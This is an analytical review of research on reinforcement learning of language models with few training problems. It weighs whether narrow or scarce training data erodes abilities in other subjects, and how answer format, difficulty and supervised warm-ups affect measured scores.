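The division by $K-1$ means that the score measures how evenly a model uses its approaches, not how many it uses. A model that uses two approaches eight times each scores 1.0, while a model that uses one approach nine times and seven others once each scores about 0.52. So although Llama had higher raw diversity than Qwen on the mathematics training problems, this doesn't establish that it tried more approaches.

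The faithfulness labels seem reasonably consistent. Cohen's kappa between o3 and two other models was 0.75 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But this check used only 16 outputs, all from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so it doesn't show how well the judges agree on Llama's outputs, whose low faithfulness is the main finding.

### Declines that the summary can hide

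Erosion might begin only after saturation, and Rahman and colleagues' summary is poorly suited to detecting it. They report the highest score reached after saturation minus the score at saturation. A model that first gained 2 points and then lost 20 would be reported as gaining 2.

By definition, this number can't be negative, because the period includes the saturation step. Yet for Llama trained on eight mathematics problems, the table shows −1.9 on MATH500 and −2.1 on AMC 2023, and the detailed results are negative on three more mathematics tests. The most likely explanation is that the calculation left out the saturation step. If so, Llama never regained the mathematics scores it had at saturation. The corresponding figures on the four science tests range from −0.4 to +1.9, so any lasting loss was mostly in the trained subject.

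This model looks worse over the full training curves than its gains at saturation suggest. In a later experiment that allowed longer completions, Rahman and colleagues describe the same Llama model as "flat or decreasing" on every test, including SCP-Hard. It hardly improved until they first gave its untuned version supervised training on written reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also found that performance on mathematics tests began to fall before step 200 in almost all their runs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model began to decline after about 100 steps when trained on one problem, but it kept improving for longer when trained on four or 16. Continued training on a very small dataset can therefore harm performance, though these declines were in mathematics, the subject of the training problems.

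### One problem, two thousand steps

Wang and colleagues' main experiments had the opposite result. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, and its accuracy on that problem approached 100% before step 100. Its average score on six mathematics tests kept rising long afterwards. When the training problem was an algebra question about wind pressure on a sail, the average rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. When it was a geometry question, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. When the team trained on 1,209 problems, the test scores began to fall before the model had mastered its training set.

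This is possible because accuracy on the training problem never reached 100%. The entropy bonus kept the model's output varied enough to cause occasional mistakes, so the reward continued to produce updates. If the model was correct 99.5% of the time, about 4% of its groups of eight would contain a mistake, or roughly five of the 128 groups in each step.

Experiments that removed parts of the training objective support this explanation. Without the entropy bonus, the model improved little after about step 150. Adding the bonus raised the average score by 2.3 points, and sampling more randomly during training added another 0.8. The KL penalty and weight decay made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the entropy bonus encourages new ways of writing, and that the single problem limits this exploration because the reward penalises those that lead to a wrong answer.

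The model overfit after about 1,400 steps on the algebra problem or 1,800 on the geometry problem, and its reasoning on the training problem became a mixture of correct steps and multilingual gibberish. By step 1,860 on the algebra problem, the gibberish included unrelated code fragments, but the model still solved 74% of MATH500 and its answers to test problems remained readable. In the test problem that Wang and colleagues show, it tried a different method from the one it had used earlier. Its science scores at similarly late steps were also above those of the base model.

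The difference in settings helps to reconcile this with the results of Rahman and colleagues, who used no entropy bonus. Their runs were also much shorter, at 496 updates. Wang and colleagues count eight updates in each of their own steps, so 100 steps amounted to 800 updates. The choice of model also matters, because Llama declined early even under Wang and colleagues' settings.

### Learning an answer that the reasoning contradicts

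Wang and colleagues' algebra problem is also a direct test of memorisation, because its answer key is slightly wrong. To earn the reward reliably, the model had to learn a number that correct arithmetic doesn't produce. The solution is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.7, but the key has 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of attempts and 12.8 in only 6.3%.

Learning the inaccurate answer, 12.8, did no visible harm. The model reached 74.8% on MATH500, compared with 73.4% when the answer key was 12.7. Wang and colleagues then tried 4, a wrong answer that the model occasionally gave before training. The model learned to give that answer reliably, but its best MATH500 score was only 57.0%. When the key was a long number that the model never guessed, and so never learned, it reached 64.4%, about the same as with the entropy bonus and no reward.

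Learning an answer far from what the reasoning supports was therefore worse than learning no answer. The 7.4-point gap is more than twice its standard error, although each result is the best score from a single run. The model trained to answer 4 still finished well above its starting score of 36.0%, so the false answer limited its improvement in mathematics but did not prevent it.

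## Whether the cause is few examples or a single subject

Each of Shrestha and colleagues' four runs used only a few problems, all from one subject, so the losses could have come from the small number of problems or from the single subject. If the cause is too few problems, adding more programming problems should protect a model's mathematical reasoning. If the cause is the single subject, 12,000 programming problems may do as much harm as 50, and the remedy is to add other subjects.

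Experiments that train a model on a single problem test whether having few examples causes the erosion, while those that use thousands of problems from one subject test whether the narrow subject does. In both, much of the measured change depends on whether the model finishes its answer in a form the grader can read.

### One mathematics problem compared with 1,209

Wang and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only on mathematics and tested them on ARC, a benchmark of school science questions. One training set was a random sample of 1,209 problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of competition mathematics. It included the two problems they also trained on individually.

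| Training set | Problems | ARC-Easy (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48.0 | 30.2 |
| Algebra problem | 1 | 52.0 | 32.2 |
| Geometry problem | 1 | 55.8 | 33.4 |
| Both problems | 2 | 52.1 | 32.4 |
| DeepScaleR sample | 1,209 | 42.2 | 29.9 |
| MATH | 7,500 | 51.6 | 32.8 |

Both runs on a single problem raised the ARC-Easy score, one of them by 7.8 points, while training on the 1,209 problems lowered it by 5.8. If having few examples caused the erosion, the single-problem runs should have done the most harm. ARC-Easy has more than 2,000 questions, so an unlucky choice of questions can't explain changes of that size. Large datasets aren't harmful in themselves either, because training on 7,500 MATH problems raised the score by 3.6 points.

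Each row comes from one training run, and Wang and colleagues tested the saved version that did best in mathematics. The ARC-Challenge scores add little evidence because the model was already close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options before this training.

Wang and colleagues also broke down the MATH500 scores by topic for 14 models, each trained on a different single problem. Twelve of the problems raised the score in all seven topics. The models trained on the other two almost never earned a reward, because one problem had a wrong answer key and the other was too hard. Their intermediate algebra scores fell by 2.1 and 11.3 points.

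Training on a problem from the tested topic brought no clear advantage. Of the 12 successful problems, the one that produced the lowest number theory score was a number theory problem. The gains show that training on one problem can also improve a model on other kinds of problems, but they don't count as transfer to other domains because these topics all belong to the trained subject.

### How much of the gain is answer format

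Before training, only about 60% of the model's MATH500 responses contained an answer in a box, where the checker looks for it. After 60 steps on the algebra problem, 97% did, and accuracy had risen from 36.0% to 69.8%. To measure how much of such gains comes from format, Wang and colleagues trained the model with a reward for any answer the checker could read, right or wrong. The table compares this with their other controls, all using the algebra problem.

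| Method | MATH500 (%) | Average of six mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| No training, solved problem shown in the prompt | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| Entropy bonus alone, no reward, 20 steps | 63.4 | 25.0 |
| Reward for a wrong answer the model never gave | 64.4 | – |
| Reward for any readable answer | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Reward for matching the answer key | 72.8 | 35.0 |

The format reward produced 29.4 of the 36.8 points gained on MATH500 (80%) and two thirds of the gain across the six tests. Rewarding the right answer added the other 7.4 points on MATH500, so training on one problem did more than fix the format.

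"Format" is a slightly misleading word for what changed. Wang and colleagues had another model, QwQ-32B, look for the correct answer anywhere in each response, boxed or not. It found one in 35.8% of the responses from before training, almost the same as the 36.0% that the checker marked correct. In the remaining responses, the model had mostly failed to reach the correct answer rather than left it unboxed, and up to about 40% of all its responses ended in repetition.

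Much of the format gain therefore came from the model learning to finish its responses. Models that repeated themselves less also gained less on MATH500 from training on the algebra problem. The small Qwen model gained 36.8 points. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, which repeated itself in about 20% of responses, gained 28.2 points, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which did so in 2%, gained 5.0.

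Learning to finish may also explain why the entropy bonus helped without any reward. A model that chooses its words more randomly is less likely to stay stuck in a loop. Wang and colleagues suspect a format effect but did not test it. The benefit was brief, because continued training with the bonus alone made the output so random that accuracy fell to zero.

Boxed answers also became more accurate. Assuming only boxed answers were counted as correct, about 60% of them were right before training and 79% after 1,860 steps. This may understate the improvement, since the problems the untrained model finished were probably easier than average.

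Prompting could replace much of the training in the larger model. When Wang and colleagues put the algebra problem and a worked solution in the 7-billion-parameter model's prompt, it scored 75.4% on MATH500 without reinforcement learning, close to the 79.2% it reached with it.

They did not run these controls on ARC. Some of the 7.8-point gain there probably comes from the model finishing more of its answers, but the published scores don't show how much.

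### How format can produce apparent losses

A test score is the product of two quantities:

$$\text{score} = f \times a$$

Here $f$ is the share of responses with an answer the grader can read, and $a$ is the accuracy of those answers. Training on one subject can raise $f$ on other subjects by teaching the model to finish its responses, but it can also lower $f$ by teaching habits that don't suit those subjects. For instance, a model trained on code might answer a mathematics problem with a program and never state the result.

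Format alone could explain the coding run's fall from 43.8% to 30.0% in mathematics only if $f$ dropped by almost a third, for example from 95% to 65%. That is a large change, but other experiments have found larger ones.

Li, Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B models on knights-and-knaves puzzles using one prompt template, the fixed text around each problem. They tested the trained models with that template and two others. The table shows the base model's coding scores in per cent.

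| Test | Before training, training template | After, training template | After, Qwen's own template | After, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 64.8 | 51.8 | 64.4 | 3.0 |
| HumanEval | 70.1 | 60.4 | 63.8 | 61.0 |

With the training template, the model seems to have lost 13 points on MBPP, about as much as Shrestha and colleagues' model lost in mathematics. With Qwen's own template, the trained model scores almost as high as the untrained one did. Format may not explain the whole loss, though, because the untrained model might also have scored higher with Qwen's template. On HumanEval, most of the loss remains even with Qwen's template.

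The instruction-tuned version was even more sensitive to the prompt. After the same training, it scored 73.2% on MATH500 with the training template and 1.8% with Qwen's template. Both scores came from the same weights, so a change in mathematical ability can't explain the difference.

Shrestha and colleagues used nearly the same prompt in training and testing, so a mismatched template probably didn't cause the losses they found. A habit learned from code could still have made some mathematics answers unreadable, and they did not report how many were unreadable.

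### One problem that draws on several sciences

Li, Huang and colleagues tried to put several subjects into a single training problem. They had OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 write about 500 problems that combined physics, chemistry and biology. Another model listed the mathematical skills each problem required, and the researchers chose the problem with the widest range, which they call Synthetic Prime.

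The problem asks how many photons of 400-nanometre light it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds in a DNA fragment of 11 base pairs. The solver has to count the bonds from the sequence (there are 30), work out the energy of one bond and of one photon, and divide:

$$\frac{30\times 20{,}000\,/\,(6.022\times10^{23})}{(6.626\times10^{-34})(3.00\times10^{8})\,/\,(400\times10^{-9})}\approx 2.005$$

Two photons fall just short, so the correct answer is 3. The answer key has 2 because the researchers used the answer the models agreed on. Like the slightly wrong key to Wang and colleagues' algebra problem, this one did no obvious harm.

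They trained Qwen2.5-7B on this problem for 140 steps. For comparison, they trained it for the same number of steps on the roughly 8,000 problems of the MATH training set and on a version of Synthetic Prime that kept the calculation but replaced the science with symbols. The scores are percentages.

| Test subject | Base model | 8,000 MATH problems | Synthetic Prime, symbols only | Synthetic Prime |
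|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20.4 | 37.2 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| Physics | 4.4 | 12.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Chemistry | 4.4 | 10.0 | 16.1 | 15.7 |
| Biology | 5.1 | 31.4 | 52.5 | 54.2 |
| Computer science | 3.3 | 25.8 | 45.4 | 48.5 |
| Average of eight subject groups | 6.4 | 19.5 | 29.4 | 30.8 |

Training on one problem worked better than training on 8,000 in every subject shown. The scientific setting doesn't seem to be the main reason, since removing it lowered the average score by only 1.4 points. An ordinary prealgebra problem from MATH also did nearly as well, averaging 29.2. This is good evidence that one problem can be enough, but weak evidence that combining subjects within it helps.

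The size of the gains is less certain. The base model scored 3.3% in computer science on multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, where guessing would give about 10%. Li, Huang and colleagues tested both models on a sample of 100 questions per subject and on all of MMLU-Pro. The trained model scored 38.4% on the sample and 37.6% on the full test, while the base model scored 4.7% on the sample and 30.3% on the full test.

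The gain therefore shrinks from 33.7 points to 7.3, almost entirely because the starting score changed. That is still far too large to be chance on a test of about 12,000 questions. On the same full test, training on 8,000 MATH problems added 1.4 points, and training on Wang and colleagues' algebra problem lowered the score by 0.6, which is within the margin of error. Whether training on one problem helps in other subjects evidently depends on the problem.

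Training on a single badly chosen problem can greatly lower a model's scores on some tests. After training on one geometry problem from MATH, the model fell from 54.8% to 26.6% on MATH500 and solved no AIME problems. Its MMLU-Pro score rose to 33.1%, about as high as after training on the other single MATH problems. Scores fell or stayed low on most tests with open-ended answers and rose on all three multiple-choice tests. That pattern looks more like a change in how the model gives its answers than a loss of mathematical knowledge, though the researchers do not analyse it.

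They repeated the main comparison three times. Across all the tests, Synthetic Prime averaged 28.2% and MATH averaged 24.6%, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.7, so the single problem's advantage did not come from one unusual run. They also compared the full MATH set with single problems taken from it. The single problems led by 14.5 points in subjects far from mathematics and by 7.7 points in subjects closer to it. These leads are inflated because they use the best of several single-problem models for each subject.

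### Thousands of mathematics problems

With a newer model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the same team found the clearest case of a large dataset eroding abilities that a single problem improved.

| Test | Base model (%) | 8,000 MATH problems (%) | Synthetic Prime (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 58.8 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (sample) | 35.9 | 30.0 | 51.9 |
| SuperGPQA (sample) | 20.9 | 10.1 | 25.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 23.4 | 16.2 | 35.0 |

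SuperGPQA covers graduate-level questions in a wide range of fields. The 10.8-point loss on 1,500 of its questions is about eight times the standard error. In longer runs with Qwen2.5-7B, scores on all three multiple-choice tests also fell as training on MATH continued, while MATH500 scores kept improving. If these losses are real, training on a single subject can erode other abilities even when there are plenty of problems.

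A similar experiment in *Where and What to Reward?* casts doubt on these results. After training the same Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 problems from the same MATH set, using PPO rather than GRPO, its GPQA-Diamond score rose from 40.9% to 43.4%. The two teams' scores for the untrained model on this test already differed by 17.5 points, which can only come from how they tested it. The other team's score of 16.2% after training on MATH is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of the apparent erosion is probably a failure to give a readable answer.

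In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found no erosion in a larger model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems from MATH and DeepScaleR, and its scores rose on all eight tests outside mathematics. GPQA-Diamond rose from 42.6% to 57.7%, a coding test from 29.7% to 40.6%, and an instruction-following test from 69.2% to 70.0%. Supervised training on another model's solutions to the same problems lowered the coding score to 21.9% and the instruction-following score to 42.3%.

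The largest gain in that experiment is again partly an artefact of a low starting score. On ACPBench, a planning test, the model's score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues, who also trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics, measured a rise from 54.3% to 66.1% on the same test. The final scores differ by less than a point, but the first gain is almost five times the second.

This matters for the summary measure that Huan and colleagues propose, the transferability index. It divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics:

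$$\text{TI}=100\times\frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}},\qquad \Delta R=\text{average of }\frac{\text{score after}-\text{score before}}{\text{score before}}$$

Each gain is relative to the starting score, so a test that starts near zero can dominate the index. The model's index for other reasoning tasks is about 80, but it would be about 15 without ACPBench. Since 15 is still positive, the conclusion that the model didn't lose ability holds, but most of the apparent transfer comes from one test.

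### Which subjects help or harm which

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* compares the widest range of subjects. It introduced Guru, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program does) and tables. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time. At both sizes, training on other subjects improved results in mathematics, code and science but helped little in logic, simulation and tables.

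The researchers attribute this to pretraining. Qwen2.5 had already been pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so training on something else could bring out abilities it already had. To reduce the effect of format, they continued each run until its validation scores levelled off, assuming the model would have learned to follow instructions by then. However, they selected the saved version with the best average across all the tests, which tends to hide losses.

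Li, Pan and colleagues found that training on puzzles improved their base model's mathematics. Its MATH500 score rose from 56.4% to 68.4% after training on 5,400 knights-and-knaves problems, and to 69.0% after training on 2,400 logic-grid puzzles instead. REASONING GYM also found that training on games improves algebra. The effect on code depended on the puzzle. Knights-and-knaves training lowered scores on both HumanEval and MBPP, while logic-grid training raised HumanEval by 4.3 points and lowered MBPP by 3.2.

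Programming is the training subject most often linked to losses in mathematics, as in the coding run and in Li, Pan and colleagues' base model. But Mistral's larger model improved in mathematics after training on coding alone, so programming doesn't always cause this harm. The effect may depend on the model's size or on whether the model has already learned to answer in a consistent format.

### What mixing subjects gains and costs

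Li, Pan and colleagues also trained the base model on mixtures of mathematics, code and puzzles. The scores below are averages over three mathematics tests, two coding tests and two puzzle tests. The last coding average doesn't appear in their text, but it follows from the other averages.

| Training subjects | Mathematics (%) | Code (%) | Puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 |
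| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 |
| Code | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 |
| Code and puzzles | 32.1 | 74.9 | 55.2 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 |
| All three | 49.8 | 73.6 | 49.7 |

Mixing all three subjects gave the best overall average and avoided any serious loss, but the model scored 12 points lower on puzzles than when it was trained on puzzles alone. Adding mathematics to a coding dataset also removed the loss in mathematics, as expected, since the model was now training on it.

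That benefit is weaker than it first appears. Once a subject is part of the training set, it no longer counts as another domain, so a good score on it doesn't show that variety protects abilities in general. A stricter test is to measure performance on the subject each mixture leaves out.

On that test, the results are mixed. Training on code and puzzles together led to higher mathematics scores than training on either alone, and training on mathematics and code together led to slightly higher puzzle scores than either alone. But mathematics and puzzles, which each did little harm to coding separately, together cut the coding average to 44.9%, about 20 points below mathematics alone and 26 below puzzles alone.

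Variety within a subject had similarly mixed effects. Training on DeepScaleR or Countdown alone cut the MBPP score to below 40%, but training on both together left it at 62.0%. On HumanEval, the model trained on both scored 66.5%, far above the one trained on Countdown alone but well below the one trained on DeepScaleR alone. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of variety, because adding a dataset also increases the number of training problems.

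The Guru experiment has the same limitation. A model trained on 18,000 problems, 3,000 from each of six subjects, did about as well on each subject as a model trained only on that subject's 3,000, and sometimes better. This shows that adding 15,000 problems from other subjects needn't weaken training on the first 3,000, but not whether 3,000 problems spread over six subjects would be better than 3,000 from one.

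*Where and What to Reward?* held the number of examples fixed, training Qwen3-4B-Base on either 5,000 mathematics problems or 5,000 questions from many fields, mostly science and engineering with some business, economics and history.

| Test | Base model (%) | Mathematics only (%) | Many fields (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 77.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 43.4 | 43.4 | 38.9 |
| HumanEval | 58.5 | 82.9 | 84.2 |
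| MBPP | 44.1 | 61.1 | 62.2 |

Training on many fields brought almost no advantage. Coding, which neither set covered much, improved by about the same amount in both runs. The only loss was 4.5 points in graduate-level science after training on the broader set, but that is less than one standard error on 198 questions. The runs also used different graders, because the broader set needed a small model to judge its answers.

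Format explains less of these gains than of those reported by Wang and colleagues. In an analysis of errors on MATH500, the base model had reasoned correctly but presented its answer badly in only 1.8% of cases. Mathematics training reduced this to 0.6%, so format in this narrow sense accounts for 1.2 of the 8.2 points gained. The choice between one subject and many seems to matter little with 5,000 problems and a model that mostly gives readable answers, but that may not hold for 50 problems.

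### Difficulty as a third possibility

The difficulty of the problems may matter more than the number of problems or subjects. The Guru researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics for 200 steps, once with the full range of difficulty and once after removing most of the easy problems. Both sets had tens of thousands of problems, so neither was small.

| Test | Full range (%) | Mostly hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
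| MATH500 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 21.7 |
| HumanEval | 82.3 | 73.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (harder coding) | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| HiTab (tables) | 56.5 | 53.5 |
| MultiHiertt (harder tables) | 32.0 | 35.5 |

Training on the harder problems gave better results in mathematics but worse ones in easy coding. The 9.2-point difference on HumanEval is about twice its standard error, so it is suggestive but not certain. The table reports the best score within the 200 steps, but the researchers describe a collapse on HumanEval after about 100 steps on the hard set. The model trained on that set therefore ended up worse than its score in the table.

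Difficulty could also explain Wang and colleagues' ARC results. The DeepScaleR problems that lowered the ARC-Easy score are generally harder than the MATH problems that raised it. The untrained model could almost solve the algebra problem, which also raised the score. No one has tested this explanation directly, and the two datasets also differ in other ways.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

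None of these studies varies the number of problems and the number of subjects independently. Rahman and colleagues varied the number of problems from 8 to 2,048 within a single subject, while *Where and What to Reward?* varied the range of subjects using thousands of problems. No one seems to have tried 50 problems spread over several subjects, which would be the most direct comparison with the runs that showed erosion.

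A decisive experiment would fill in a grid:

| Distinct problems | One subject | Two subjects | Four subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 48 per subject | 24 per subject | 12 per subject |
| 480 | 480 per subject | 240 per subject | 120 per subject |
| 4,800 | 4,800 per subject | 2,400 per subject | 1,200 per subject |

Every run would start from the same model, make the same total number of attempts, and use problems that the model initially solves about equally often. At least one test subject would have to stay out of all the training sets. Scores in that subject should improve with more training problems if scarcity causes the erosion, and with more training subjects if the single subject causes it. If adding subjects helps only when there are few problems, both matter.

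The experiment would need to rotate subjects so that the one-subject column doesn't just measure the effect of code. It would also need several draws of problems for each cell, especially in the top row. The strategy theorem suggests that these steps are needed because the result depends on which approaches the problems reward, which the numbers of problems and subjects indicate only roughly.

The researchers would also have to record the share of readable answers separately from the accuracy of those answers. Otherwise, a lower score could again mean either that the model reasons worse or that it has stopped answering in the expected form. Five draws for each of the nine cells would cost about $2,800, excluding testing, if each run cost $63 like the original coding run.

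## Teaching long reasoning before the reinforcement learning

Shrestha and colleagues tested a remedy that leaves the small training set unchanged. Before any reinforcement learning, they trained the model to imitate long written reasoning about logic puzzles. They report that this warm-up helps a model keep its ability in other subjects. It clearly did so in one of their runs, but in another the warmed-up model lost more of that ability than a model trained without the warm-up.

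### The puzzles and their solutions

The puzzles take place on an island with two kinds of inhabitants: knights, who make only true statements, and knaves, who make only false ones. In one of the smallest, Riley says that Lucas is not a knave, Emily says that Lucas and Riley are both knights, and Lucas says that Emily is either a knight or a knave. Lucas's statement has to be true, so he is a knight. That makes Riley's statement true, which makes Riley a knight and Emily's statement true, so all three are knights.

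Shrestha and colleagues chose these puzzles because they require careful reasoning but no knowledge of mathematics or programming. They set aside 500 of their 5,000 puzzles for testing and had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, write solutions to the other 4,500. On the puzzle above, QwQ-32B found the answer early, then checked it many times by assuming that one inhabitant or another was a knave. They wanted the smaller model to learn this habit of checking, so they kept every solution, including wrong ones.

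They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the solutions for three passes, or about 1,100 updates, and its accuracy on the held-out puzzles rose from 19.4% to 81%. The warmed-up model then went through the same four reinforcement learning runs as the base model.

### Gains from the warm-up alone

The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy, in per cent, after supervised training and before reinforcement learning. The s1K dataset contains 1,000 curated long solutions from many subjects.

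| Supervised training data | MATH | HumanEval+ | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 32.5 | 29.2 |
| 4,500 puzzles, long solutions from QwQ-32B | 54.0 | 47.8 | 38.2 |
| 1,000 puzzles, long solutions from QwQ-32B | 51.8 | 35.1 | 32.9 |
| Puzzles, long solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 51.2 | 53.5 | 34.6 |
| s1K | 53.9 | 39.5 | 28.1 |
| Puzzles, short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B | 11 | – | – |

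The full warm-up raised every score by 9 to 15 points. It also helped most of the other models Shrestha and colleagues tried. Across eight base models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, 21 of 24 scores rose. The largest model went from 55.6% to 77.4% on MATH, but the weakest models gained little. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, rose only from 6.8% to 8.5% on MATH.

The number of puzzles mattered more than the researchers suggest. With 1,000 puzzles, the coding gain shrank from 15.3 points to 2.6, though they describe the results as slightly lower.

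Training on short solutions cut the MATH score to a quarter of what it had been. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the long reasoning, and that without it the model just overfits to the puzzles. But this control changed the teacher as well as the length of the solutions. The size of the loss may also depend on the training settings, since even with long solutions the model could overfit to the puzzles at a learning rate 20 times higher than the one they chose.

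*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) also shows how much these settings matter. Changing only the learning rate and batch size of supervised training turned a 33-point loss of earlier abilities into a gain of about half a point. These settings may also affect the comparison with s1K, which used the higher learning rate. After training on s1K, the 14-billion-parameter model's coding score fell from 64.3% to 24.3%. In a second run, with half that learning rate and more passes over the data, it still fell to 31.4%.

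### Losses measured from each model's own starting point

Shrestha and colleagues compare the warmed-up model with the original base model, but the table below compares each model after the reinforcement learning with the same model just before it. The table covers the eight comparisons where the test subject differed from the training subject.

| Training set | Test | Without warm-up (%) | With warm-up (%) |
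|---|---|---|---|
| 50 coding problems | MATH | 43.8 → 30.0 (−13.8) | 54.0 → 52.6 (−1.4) |
| 50 coding problems | MMLU-Pro | 29.2 → 27.4 (−1.8) | 38.2 → 36.2 (−2.0) |
| 100 MATH problems | HumanEval+ | 32.5 → 25.7 (−6.8) | 47.8 → 31.1 (−16.7) |
| 100 MATH problems | MMLU-Pro | 29.2 → 28.8 (−0.4) | 38.2 → 39.2 (+1.0) |
| 100 history questions | MATH | 43.8 → 35.3 (−8.5) | 54.0 → 50.5 (−3.5) |
| 100 history questions | HumanEval+ | 32.5 → 37.1 (+4.6) | 47.8 → 49.8 (+2.0) |
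| 100 physics questions | MATH | 43.8 → 46.8 (+3.0) | 54.0 → 54.3 (+0.3) |
| 100 physics questions | HumanEval+ | 32.5 → 38.4 (+5.9) | 47.8 → 48.5 (+0.7) |

The warmed-up model had higher final scores in all eight comparisons, so it is the better choice if only final performance matters. Its average loss was no smaller, though, with a mean change of about −2.5 points, compared with −2.2 without the warm-up. Most of the warmed-up model's average loss comes from a large drop in coding after the MATH run. Excluding the coding scores from that run, the averages are −0.4 with the warm-up and −1.6 without it.

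The coding run is the best evidence that a warm-up can protect other abilities. The warmed-up model lost 1.4 points in mathematics, which could easily be chance. The model without the warm-up lost 12.4 points more, a difference nearly three times its standard error.

The MATH run suggests the opposite. The warmed-up model lost 16.7 points in coding, more than the 15.3 points it had gained from the warm-up. Shrestha and colleagues report a drop of 1.4 points because they measure from the base model's 32.5%. The 16.7-point loss is more than two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. It's less certain that the warm-up made the loss worse, because the coding losses with and without the warm-up differ by only a little more than the standard error of that difference.

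The models also trained for different lengths of time before these tests. In the coding run, the warmed-up model reached its best coding score after 50 updates and the plain model after 100. The paper lists those scores alongside the scores in other subjects, which suggests that both sets come from the same saved versions. If so, the warmed-up model had half as many updates in which its math could get worse. In the MATH run, the warmed-up model also peaked earlier, after 100 updates compared with 250 for the plain model, but having fewer updates didn't protect its coding.

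### Longer answers did not always prevent losses

Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the warm-up preserves general reasoning by keeping answers long. The table shows the warmed-up model's average completion length in tokens.

| Reinforcement learning on | MATH | HumanEval+ | MMLU-Pro | Trained MMLU-Pro subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (warm-up only) | 1,624 | 1,206 | 2,204 | Physics 3,608; history 1,083 |
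| 50 coding problems | 1,269 | 351 | 1,336 | – |
| 100 MATH problems | 1,206 | 1,235 | 1,630 | – |
| 100 history questions | 1,117 | 863 | 1,112 | History 818 |
| 100 physics questions | 1,366 | 1,371 | 1,348 | Physics 1,821 |

The coding run fits their suggestion. It shortened the warmed-up model's mathematics answers by 22%, but they were still nearly twice as long as the base model's before any training.

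The large coding loss doesn't fit this pattern. After the MATH run, the warmed-up model solved about a third fewer coding problems, even though its answers were slightly longer. The run may have taught it to finish with a short boxed answer, as mathematics problems require, when the coding test needed a working function. The paper doesn't report how many programs failed for that reason.

History was the only trained subject in which the warmed-up model finished below the plain model, at 35.7% against 39.7%. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the warmed-up model could not stop reasoning at length, even where a direct answer works better. That may be right, but with 281 test questions the gap is about one standard error, so it could be due to chance.

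In the other three trained subjects, the warmed-up model finished 5 to 8 points ahead. After training on 100 MATH problems, it scored 64.5%, slightly more than the 63.2% the plain model reached after training on all 7,500.

### Full reasoning compared with final solutions

Rahman and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B to run a cleaner test of whether the long reasoning matters. They took 43,500 mathematics problems from OpenThoughts-114K, a public collection of solved problems, and kept only those with correct answers and reasoning that fit within 8,192 tokens. They trained some copies of the model to write out the full reasoning and others to write only the final solution. They then trained all the copies by reinforcement learning on eight mathematics problems.

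The researchers also varied the starting point. Some copies began as the ordinary base model, and others first went through continued pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The researchers used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as a reference and reported the results as curves rather than exact scores.

| Starting model | Supervised training on | After reinforcement learning on eight problems |
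|---|---|---|
| Base | Full reasoning | Modest gains |
| Base | Final solutions | Flat or falling |
| Base plus 52 billion tokens | Full reasoning | Largest gains |
| Base plus 52 billion tokens | Final solutions | Little improvement |
| Instruct | Nothing further | Flat or falling |

The pattern was similar on two mathematics tests and on the science test SCP-Hard. It also held when the reward came from agreement among the model's own answers instead of an answer key. With 70% of the answer key wrong, though, the ordinary base model did not improve after either kind of supervised training. Training on full reasoning also made the written steps support the answers more often and made the reward level off later.

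A stronger teacher can't fully explain the difference, because both groups learned from the same collection of solutions to the same problems. The full reasoning did contain more text, about 1 billion training tokens compared with 0.27 billion. Rahman and colleagues call both amounts negligible beside the 52 billion tokens of pretraining, which is fair for the copies that had that pretraining but not for those without it.

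They conclude that Llama needs supervised training on explicit reasoning to learn much from so few problems. The experiment supports this for one 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. It doesn't show how much the supervised training reduces erosion, because they didn't apply reinforcement learning directly to a copy of the base model.

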